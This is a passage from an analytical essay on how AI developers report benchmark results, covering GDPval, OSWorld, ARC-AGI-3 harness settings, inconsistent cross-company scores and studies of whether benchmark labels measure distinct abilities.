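Presentation also affects the result. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) notes that Claude Opus 4.1, the leader in the first round, won 14% of comparisons when the product was plain text, but 45% for spreadsheets and 48% for slides. Different occupations produce different kinds of file, so appearance doesn't explain the whole difference. But Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. They also raised GPT-5's win rate by five points with a prompt that told it to check its work, mostly for formatting faults. Clients care about how a report looks, but accurate figures matter more to an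 accountant's client.

Even so, GDPval is a much better basis for claims about work than an exam. Like the typing test for typists, it samples the job itself, so there is no need to show that exam scores predict job performance. The graders know what a usable product looks like in their field. The score supports a claim about producing documents to a clear brief, which is a large part of many office jobs.

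### From an occupation to economic value

OpenAI also announced that GPT-5.2 had done GDPval tasks at more than 11 times the speed of professionals and less than 1% of the cost. These figures cover only the model's own running time and fees. Someone still has to check the work and redo it if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time saved when a professional tries the model once:

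speed-up = H / (M + R + (1 − w) × H)

Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task, and reviewing the model's work took an average of 109 minutes. Before any checking, GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a professional, so it took about 4.5 minutes per task. Its work was good enough on 39% of tasks. Having a professional redo the other 61% adds an average of 246 minutes per task, for a total of about 360 minutes. Using GPT-5 this way is therefore 1.12 times as fast as having a professional do every task.

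Assuming review takes as long as before, the same formula gives a speed-up for GPT-5.2 of about 1.5 times if reviewers accept every tie, and about 1.2 times if they accept only clear wins. An employer would notice either improvement, but both are far below 11 times.

These estimates could be too low. In the formula, the professional starts again whenever the model loses, although graders most often rated GPT-5's losing work "acceptable but subpar". The formula also ignores the time that firms already spend checking each other's work. But the estimates could be too high, because the formula leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. Graders called about 3% of GPT-5's losing products catastrophic, which would be nearly 2% of everything it produced, and a law firm might lose more from one such brief than it saved on fifty others.

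The $3 trillion in wages therefore measures how much people in these occupations earn, not how much a model could earn or save. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to build a general test on shares of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields, such as chip design and cybersecurity. The best model scores only 12% on their rival benchmark. Their criticism matters for predicting AI companies' revenue, but GDPval's spread of ordinary occupations is more useful for judging how AI might affect nurses and clerks.

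*The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), published by OpenAI's economists on December 2, reports that larger gains on GDPval go with faster growth in businesses' use of OpenAI's most advanced models. This is the right kind of evidence because it connects test scores to behaviour outside the test. But businesses can use a model more without producing anything more valuable, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells the models.

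### When the developer writes the purpose

Independent researchers created GPQA, so a reader can compare OpenAI's description of the test with theirs. For GDPval, OpenAI wrote both the stated purpose and the marketing claims. If it describes the test broadly from the start, it can match that description in its announcements and still claim too much. It is better to compare the announcements with GDPval's tasks and stated limits.

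OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the 220 requests with their files, stating the limits plainly, and reporting first results in which a competitor's model led with 47.6% wins or ties. In the conference version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues (2026) also narrowed the description in the abstract from "tasks" to "knowledge-work tasks".

OpenAI also trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether it could raise the model's GDPval score, and the score rose. Training a model to do office work is legitimate, but as with the bug-fixing models in the previous section, the improvement may not extend to other kinds of task.

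### A desktop, a chore and a script

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *OSWorld* to test AI agents on open-ended tasks in real software, because earlier tests had used only a few websites or simplified programs. They collected 369 tasks from forums, tutorials, other benchmarks and their own experience. The tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, mostly with free programs such as the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP.

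The model gets an instruction and usually a picture of the screen. It replies with a mouse or keyboard action, gets the result, and continues until it reports that the task is finished. A script then checks only the final state of the computer, so the steps the model took don't affect the score. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, for example, the script checks whether any remain in the browser's data. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and the model gets the point for identifying them as impossible.

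Xie and colleagues based the human baseline on computer science students who had basic computer skills but had never used these programs. The students completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes per task. The best model at the time completed 12.24%. The baseline was good enough to show that the tasks were feasible and that models were far behind, but it wasn't meant for comparing models with people when their scores are only a few points apart.

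Epoch AI later reviewed every task and found that about 15% need only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In another 30%, a model can replace much of the clicking with typed commands and short programs. For instance, it can write a few lines of Python to fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet. So nearly half of the benchmark requires little or no use of the graphical interface, the windows and menus that most people think of as "using a computer".

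Xie and colleagues deliberately included command-line work in OSWorld. A model could therefore improve its score without getting any better at using menus and buttons, which matters to a company whose accounting program has only those.

Most of the tasks are also small, such as filling the background of a picture with green, and half need six steps or fewer. About 10% of all the tasks have serious errors, and many others are ambiguous. For example, Epoch AI's two reviewers couldn't agree on what a request to "align" a text box meant. They concluded that a near-perfect score would show that a model can do simple, realistic tasks in common open-source programs on Linux.

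### Which humans?

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4 had scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". A footnote cites the OSWorld paper for the human score but doesn't mention that it came from a group of students using unfamiliar software. Their score doesn't establish how well people in general would do. Someone who makes slides in LibreOffice every day would probably have done better.

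The students also took an earlier version of the test than GPT-5.4 did. Their 72.4% dates from 2024, and the July 2025 revision changed most of the instructions and scoring scripts, partly to correct errors. The students might well have scored higher on the corrected version, and GPT-5.4 leads them by only 2.6 points, or about nine tasks.

The same announcement notes that an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 74.0% with a new setting that let it see the screen at full resolution. OpenAI had previously reported 64.7%. The change moved the model from well below "human performance" to slightly above it. The higher score isn't wrong, since seeing the screen is part of using a computer, but the model hadn't become more capable of office work.

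Models have since scored well above the student baseline. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best system at 90.2%. The details of the baseline hardly affect whether these systems beat the students, but they still matter for a claim about experienced office workers, whom nobody has tested. If about a tenth of the tasks are still faulty, there is also little room left for scores to improve.

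### Longer tasks and larger claims

OSWorld 2.0, from the same team, replaces the short chores with tasks much closer in length to a working day. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints each. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints that a model passes, with some counting more than others, and the full score is the share of tasks on which it passes all of them.

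Giving credit for partly completed tasks can greatly raise a model's score. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*, Claude Opus 5 has a partial score of 77.67% but completes only 44.33% of the tasks. If a model does most of a two-hour job, it may save the person who delegated it an hour, or finding the missing step may take that person longer than doing the whole job.

In September, under its "best computer use model" heading, OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. This is a partial score on the tasks that work offline, which OpenAI discloses in the results table but not in the paragraph under the heading. The score is close to the students' 72.4%, but it comes from a different benchmark with a different scoring rule. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% on the same offline tasks, so GPT-6 Astra's small lead gives "best" some support against that rival.

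At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was reasonable to call Astra the first model of the "AGI era" (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also reports that OpenAI once defined AGI as a system that does all economically valuable work at least as well as humans. GDPval was built to measure economically valuable work, yet it is missing from Astra's table of professional results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* also noted that one of OpenAI's own economic benchmarks was missing. OpenAI gave no reason. GPT-5.4 had already reached 83.0% wins or ties on GDPval in March, so the test may have become less useful for showing progress.

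In the table, Astra has the highest scores on both AutomationBench (41.4%) and OpenAI's internal data science tasks (40.9%). These results are good evidence that Astra was better than the other models at those tasks, but they don't support OpenAI's slogan in a post for business customers a week later, which described Astra as "built for all the work businesses need to get done".

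## Can the score be compared with the scores beside it?

The GPT-6 Astra announcement also reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games. On the same day, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published a second score of 62.7% for the same model on the same games. The foundation had run the model in two harnesses, which differed in what information carried over from one move to the next.

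### What ARC-AGI is for

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI in 2019. He argued that being good at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can achieve it with enough training data, and that a better test would measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". The ARC-AGI series is meant to measure the gap between current AI and that standard.

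In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the two people who took the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, between 2 and 10 members of the public attempted each puzzle, and every puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two of them. Any one person might still miss many of the puzzles.

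Models now do very well on both versions of ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best ARC-AGI-2 score in the foundation's yearly contest rose from 24.03% to 91.25%. The contest winner's score can't be compared directly with GPT-6.2's, because contest entries have to work offline within a fixed computing budget and face a different hidden set of puzzles from the commercial models.

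ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with turn-based games that have no instructions. The model has to try things, work out the rules and the goal, then plan its moves. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it.

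Each level's baseline excludes people who gave up on it, so the standard is higher than an average player's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48%. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is also true, but, as with ARC-AGI-2, it describes the games rather than a typical person's score. A reader who confuses the two will think that a model at 40% is much further behind people than it is.

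### A player that forgets its own reasoning

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness. OpenAI was puzzled because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, so it looked at the records of the benchmark games. After each action, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again every turn, although it could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

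OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the benchmark's public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves provider-specific settings out of its official scores to keep the comparison fair. People also disagreed about whether the official harness had used an older type of OpenAI connection that lacked features Claude's connection already had. If it had, a harness meant to be neutral put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

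By September, ARC Prize had decided to publish both kinds of result. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the provider adapter, keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives several models' scores with each harness.

| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | Not listed |
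| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2's standard score as 79%, while Faisal gives it as 81.2%. The 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's list of results, which has one figure per model and doesn't name the harness. It must be the adapter score, since it is far above both standard figures. The same list gives Opus 5's standard score of 30.2%, so the organizers' own list mixes the two conditions.

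On ARC-AGI-3, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 9 to 11 points in the standard harness but trails it by about 2 points with the adapter. Each company could therefore truthfully announce that it had the best model on the benchmark.

### Which figure answers Chollet's question?

I think the adapter score suits Chollet's purpose better. Learning a game means building on what one has already worked out, and a player who loses that after every move can't learn much. The people who set the baseline could remember what they had worked out. OpenAI's two settings are also general ones that its customers use for ordinary work, and they contain no hints about the games.

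The higher score with the adapter also did not come from using more computing. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without it. On the games Astra solved both with and without the adapter, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks of text in which providers measure and bill a model's work).

The computing budget made a big difference only in the standard harness. When ARC Prize lowered Astra's reasoning effort from "max" to "low", its standard score fell from 62.7% to 17.5%, but its adapter score fell only from 98.6% to 98.0%. ARC Prize had little time to test Claude Opus 5 and ran it only at "high" effort (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), so its score of 30.2% might have been higher at "max".

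There is still a good case for the standard harness. It gives every provider's model the same minimal interface and leaves the model to decide what is worth writing down, which is a useful skill. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Outsiders can read the model's notes, whereas the reasoning the adapter preserves is hidden even from ARC Prize. Standard scores also still separate the leading models, while adapter scores are already close to the maximum.

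Other custom harnesses change the test much more. In one called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own code, and it built maze solvers and small software libraries for particular games. ARC Prize notes that its human players had no such tools, so these results measure the model and its tools together. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, announced that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%, but ARC Prize has not verified the higher score. If it holds on the hidden games, it would suggest that Opus 5 was capable of far more in July than its official score indicated.

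The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right that the score depends on the harness, which a reader of the announcement could easily miss, but its headline goes too far. With the same two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, so most of the gap to 99.9% must come from improvements in the model.

In OpenAI's results table, Astra's 99.9% appears beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it ran Astra with two changed settings "to better match real-world performance", but doesn't mention that the other two scores come from the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra's score is 62.7%, which is still more than twice the next-highest score in the table. OpenAI could therefore have reported a strong result without comparing scores from different settings.

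### What a perfect score implies

With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to solve games but to need much more trial and error than people. It now acknowledges that this expectation was wrong for the leading models, and it calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization.

It also repeats a warning from the benchmark's launch that a model could reach the top score without being an AGI. In the games, the same action always has the same effect and there is a fixed goal to find. Most real projects are messier, and someone often has to decide what the goal should be. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether models can come up with new ideas.

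A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore good evidence that a system can quickly learn small, unfamiliar games with fixed rules. That ability is much closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than what an exam measures, but the benchmark leaves most of "any skill a human can" untested.

### Earlier mismatches

OpenAI's May 2024 table for GPT-4o had a similar problem. It listed the model at 88.7% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Chan found that GPT-4o had written out its reasoning before each answer, a technique called chain of thought, while the rival models in the table had not. Tested the same way as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cuts its lead over Claude 3 Opus (86.8%) from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI mentioned in the caption that GPT-4o had used chain of thought, but not that the other models hadn't.

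Anthropic had made a different mistake two months earlier. It compared Claude 3 Opus with the scores OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 in March 2023, although OpenAI had since replaced that model with GPT-4 Turbo. Anthropic added a footnote about higher scores Microsoft researchers had reported for GPT-4, perhaps because of better prompts. Chan read the researchers' code and found that they had used GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores.

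The error didn't necessarily mislead anyone about which model was better. Chan used all these models and thought Claude 3 was, when it came out, slightly ahead of the whole GPT-4 family. He also points out that outsiders had trouble picking the right version to compare with, since OpenAI often updated its models without publishing new scores.

In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a score that put it second in Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. Meta had earned that score with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was different from the version people could download. The announcement mentioned only in passing that the Arena entry was experimental. When the downloadable version joined the ranking, it ranked far lower.

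The scores were real in all three cases. GPT-4o's advantage came from the prompt, Claude 3's came from being compared with an older competing model, and Llama 4's rank came from a model that the public couldn't use.

### Is the tested model the one on sale?

Developers still test models that differ from what customers get. GPT-6 Astra scored its 100% on ExploitBench, the test of software attacks, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. The released model won't write even a demonstration of such an attack. Removing the safeguards makes sense to find out how dangerous the model could be. But a security company deciding whether to subscribe can't buy the version that scored 100%, at least until OpenAI gives the company wider access.

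The announcement discloses this in its cybersecurity section. It also has a general note that OpenAI ran its tests in a research environment or through its developer service, and that ChatGPT may give slightly different answers.

Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. On SRE-Bench, in which a model works out how a program functions without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. OpenAI's table uses the one-attempt scores for both, which is the fair choice. A four-attempt score is useful only to someone who can tell which of the four answers is right. That may be easy if the answer is a program that either runs or crashes, but checking a legal opinion could take as long as writing one.

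### Four coding scores in one week

In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released models with results on DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) collects the launch figures: 67.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Going by these figures, Meta's model was the best of the four at coding and Anthropic's was the worst.

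Marie objects that the four figures don't come from one experiment. Each company tested its own model in a setup it only partly described, and took most of its rivals' scores from other sources. Google says in its notes on methods that it took most competitors' results from their developers or from public leaderboards. One of its figures for Claude Opus 5 came from an Anthropic announcement published that week. Marie also found that OpenAI's table repeats whole runs of Anthropic's numbers.

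Copying a published score can be fairer than running a rival's model in an unfamiliar setup. Marie objects to unequal treatment. A company may try many configurations of its new model and report the best score beside an older or less carefully tuned result for a competitor.

The scores for models that several companies tested or cited show how large the differences can be.

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's figure | Meta's figure |
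| --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench (office workflows), Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

The AutomationBench scores Meta reports are about twice those Anthropic reports. The companies may have used different versions of the benchmark, different tools or different time limits. Both report a higher score for Opus 5 than for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a reader who compared Anthropic's score for Opus 5 (26.9%) with Meta's score for GPT-5.6 Sol (46.7%) would conclude the opposite.

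The four DeepSWE scores span 8 points, and in coding, a difference in harness can easily account for a gap of that size. Marie mentions that SWE-agent, a harness for bug-fixing tasks, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points without any change to the model. The scores are enough to show that all four models are good at these tasks, but not to rank them.

### How often do reported scores hold up?

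Epoch AI compared developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the results of its own tests. It chose the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
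| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. Llama 4 Maverick's result held up too, although its Chatbot Arena ranking had not. Mistral hadn't published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed.

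The check could have missed small exaggerations. Epoch AI's standard errors were between 2.0 and 3.2 points, so the check could flag a published score only if it was off by at least about 4 to 6 points. Six of the seven developer-reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and all seven together averaged 1.1 points higher. If each score were equally likely to be above or below Epoch AI's, at least six of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time. Developers' scores may therefore tend to be slightly higher, perhaps because developers know the best settings for their own models.

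GPQA is also one of the easiest benchmarks to repeat. The model picks one of four answers, and it needs no tools or memory of earlier steps. Agreement between developers' and independent testers' GPQA scores is good evidence that developers don't make up their numbers. But we can't infer much from it about DeepSWE or ARC-AGI-3, where two honest testers can get very different results.

### When the average winner loses most of the tasks

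Suppose that testers have run every model under the same conditions. A higher average still may not mean what people expect from the phrase "state of the art". Oh (2026), in *Position*, tested three things that readers might assume about a model with the better average:

- The lead is large enough to matter. Oh divides the average lead by the standard deviation of the leads on the individual tasks, and the result has to be above 0.2.
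- The model usually wins. It has to do better on more than 60% of the tasks.
- The lead doesn't depend on a few tasks. Reversing the order has to require removing more than 20% of them.

The six coding results in OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra can serve as an example, though they come from separate benchmarks and one is an index. Astra leads Claude Fable 5 by 13.6, 13.4 and 4.2 points on three of them and trails by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 on the others. Its average lead is 5.1 points, or 0.75 standard deviations, and reversing it would require removing three of the six results. Astra passes on size and stability but fails on consistency because it wins only half of the comparisons.

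Oh applied these tests to ten public leaderboards, covering language models, speech recognition, image understanding, video generation, data tables and forecasting. On most of them, he compared every pair among the top 20 models. Across all ten, the model with the better average failed at least one test in more than half of the pairs. The failure rate ranged from 39% on MMLU to 75% on one of the forecasting leaderboards. On LiveBench, the other general benchmark for language models, it was 44%.

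On MMLU, failures were most common among the top 10 models, the ones most likely to be called state of the art. The failure rate was about the same whether Oh used 7 of the benchmark's subjects or all 57.

Failing one of these tests isn't always serious. Astra's three losses to Fable 5 are tiny, yet the consistency test gives each of them as much weight as a win by 13 points. Oh also counts every pair of leading models, including many that nobody has made a claim about. And "state of the art" can also mean just the best result so far, which a top average establishes. Oh would rather have researchers write "ranks first on this benchmark" and add how many of the tasks the model won, since they already have the data.

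That wording would be harder to use in a release announcement, where "state of the art" often covers whole fields. OpenAI calls Astra state of the art on "software engineering, cybersecurity, science, and professional work", none of which has an agreed set of tasks. It also introduces Astra as the world's most intelligent model, but in its own table three Claude models score higher than Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

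## Do benchmarks with different labels measure different abilities?

Artificial Analysis combines benchmarks with very different labels into one index, which is reasonable if they all measure much the same thing. But if they do, it is less clear why a developer would be wrong to call a coding test a reasoning test. Critics of release announcements usually assume that a benchmark's stated purpose accurately describes what it measures, and that assumption also needs checking.

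### How well do benchmark authors support their own descriptions?

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini cut these to 522. Finally, 29 experts picked the 445 that introduced a new language-model benchmark or substantially changed an existing one.

One expert answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, such as whether it defined the ability it tested. A second expert sorted the answers into categories, and the first checked the result. The team also reviewed 46 of the papers twice. Agreement between the two reviews averaged 0.524 on a scale that corrects for matches expected by chance. For a yes-or-no question, this would mean the reviews matched about 76% of the time, so the team's percentages are approximate.

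About 22% of the papers didn't define what they were measuring, about 37% gave a definition that the reviewers considered contested, and about 41% gave a widely accepted one. Contested definitions were common for terms such as "harmlessness". In 46.6% of the papers, the authors offered no evidence that the benchmark measured what they said it did, even though merely suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better counted as evidence. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or margins of error to compare models.

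A benchmark's stated purpose is a claim that needs evidence, and often nobody has provided any. Branford and Kraft conclude that the lack of validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That goes too far, because a set of programming problems tests some kind of programming even if nobody has argued that it does.

### Two checks from psychology

Comparing a benchmark with others can provide that evidence. A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities.

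When people say that two tests of AI models agree, they usually mean that the tests rank the models in a similar order. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The table gives invented correlations for two reasoning tests and two knowledge tests, first in a case where the labels correspond to different abilities and then in a case where they don't.

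| Pair of tests | Labels pick out different abilities | Labels make no difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning A and Reasoning B | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Knowledge A and Knowledge B | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Reasoning A and Knowledge A | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Reasoning A and Knowledge B | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning B and Knowledge A | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Reasoning B and Knowledge B | 0.35 | 0.80 |

In the first case, pairs with the same label average 0.80 and pairs with different labels average 0.35. In the second case, both averages are 0.78. Someone who compared only the two reasoning tests would find strong agreement in either case and might wrongly conclude that both measured reasoning in particular.

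It is harder to say how low the correlation between different abilities should be. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers first need a theory of how abilities relate. Such a theory might predict that reasoning scores correlate with working memory but not with social intelligence. Without one, researchers can't tell whether a correlation of 0.6 between reasoning and knowledge scores reflects flawed tests or a real link between those abilities in the models.

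### Fifty-six benchmarks and fifty-three models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both checks to real benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what each one's creators said it measured. They dropped four because the leading models' scores were too similar, and four more because the scores depended on how a model formatted its answers.

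Tests of reasoning, knowledge and comprehension agreed no better, on average, with tests that had the same label than with tests that had a different one. The difference between the averages was 0.00, as in the right-hand column of the invented table. It was −0.01 for models released before October 2024 and 0.00 for later ones. Summarization tests did differ from the others, and the team left them out of this comparison.

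Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias", often agreed only weakly or even ranked models in opposite orders. Because a word like "bias" can cover several unrelated problems, Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof of bad design.

Their method can detect a real difference between labels. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it wrongly turns down harmless ones. Scores on the two had an average correlation of −0.42, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. The team also tried to predict models' individual answers, assuming either that a pair of benchmarks measured one shared ability or that each measured a separate one. Assuming separate abilities improved predictions most for pairs of refusal and over-refusal tests, and hardly improved them for pairs of reasoning and knowledge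 tests.

BBQ, a widely used bias test, turned out to track reasoning. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% interval, 0.07 to 0.23). This doesn't prove that BBQ is unrelated to bias, since the bias tests agree poorly with each other. But a new model with a higher score may be less biased or may just read more carefully.

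BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues found in the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer who reports it under "bias" is using the label from the original BBQ paper, so a reader who checked that paper would find nothing wrong with the label.

How a benchmark is scored also affected the rankings. Benchmarks in which an AI model grades free-form answers tended to rank models similarly, regardless of the benchmarks' labels. The researchers estimated what makes two benchmarks agree and found that sharing this grading method had a large effect, while sharing a label had none. When they divided the formats more finely, a shared label did increase agreement, but only half as much as a shared format.

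These results cover tests in which a model answers each question once, so they may not hold for agents. A high correlation also doesn't prove that two tests measure the same thing, just as arm length and leg length are correlated but distinct. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) compares what the questions in 20 benchmarks demand, instead of how models rank on them, and finds considerable differences. It also finds that the questions in many benchmarks barely differ in the demand they are supposed to test, or differ in demands that they shouldn't. The labels therefore seem to carry some information about the tasks, even though they don't help much in predicting which models will do well.

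### Is economic work a separate ability?

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used newer benchmarks, including some for agents, to examine whether tests of economically valuable work measure anything that other tests miss. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, which ran all the tests itself and had published the results by July 6, 2026. They covered 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one reasoning setting. The four "economic" benchmarks were GDPval, the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1, and two tests of conversational agents, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. The main results rest on the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

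The structural test checked whether the economic benchmarks form a group of their own. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could explain why the scores rise and fall together. Each of the 12 benchmarks contributes one unit of variation. The largest shared pattern accounts for 9.53 of the 12 units, or 79%, and the second largest for 0.91. Random data of the same size can produce a second pattern of up to about 1.57, so Zhu kept a single factor. Zhu still found only one after adjusting every score for the model's release date. By the rule fixed in advance, the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own.

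In the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. One method used only the average of the eleven, and another used three factors, which could capture patterns that the average loses. If models differed only in one general ability, the extra factors shouldn't help. For the economic benchmarks, the average explained 77% of the variation and the three factors explained 81%. The typical error fell by about 9%, a modest but statistically significant gain. This gain appeared with the linear methods that predicted best. With methods based on decision trees, which predicted worse, the average gave better predictions than the three factors.

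The structural test found one factor, while the predictive test favored several, partly because the structural test is more demanding. It requires a second factor to stand out clearly from random variation, which is difficult with 96 configurations, but a much weaker pattern can still improve a prediction.

The two tests also address different questions. Using three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the gain had little to do with economic work in particular. When Zhu hid GDPval, the other three economic benchmarks were still available to help predict it, and Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four at once would have been a stronger test. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Models probably differ in more than one way, but Zhu's results don't establish that economic work is one of them.

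### The case for the developers

These findings suggest a good defense of developers who relabel benchmarks. Researchers wrote GPQA to study how people can supervise AI, but a developer who cites it as evidence that a model is intelligent can argue that this original purpose hardly matters. Models that do well on GPQA also tend to do well at programming, mathematics and office work, so a high score is evidence of overall strength.

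Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, which suggests that benchmarks with different labels partly measure the same ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as math or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, GPQA Diamond has the largest weight of any benchmark in the general component. This makes OpenAI's description of it as "a difficult intelligence benchmark" seem more reasonable, although several other benchmarks have almost the same weight.

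On this view, relabeling does readers little harm. Someone who sees LiveCodeBench under "reasoning" will expect the model to do well on reasoning tests, and will usually be right. Leaving out some benchmarks also does less harm, because the missing scores would mostly have shown the same pattern. A strictly accurate label could even be worse for readers. "Answers multiple-choice science questions" describes what o1 did on GPQA, but anyone who relied on that label alone would have underestimated the model, which was also much better than its predecessor at mathematics.

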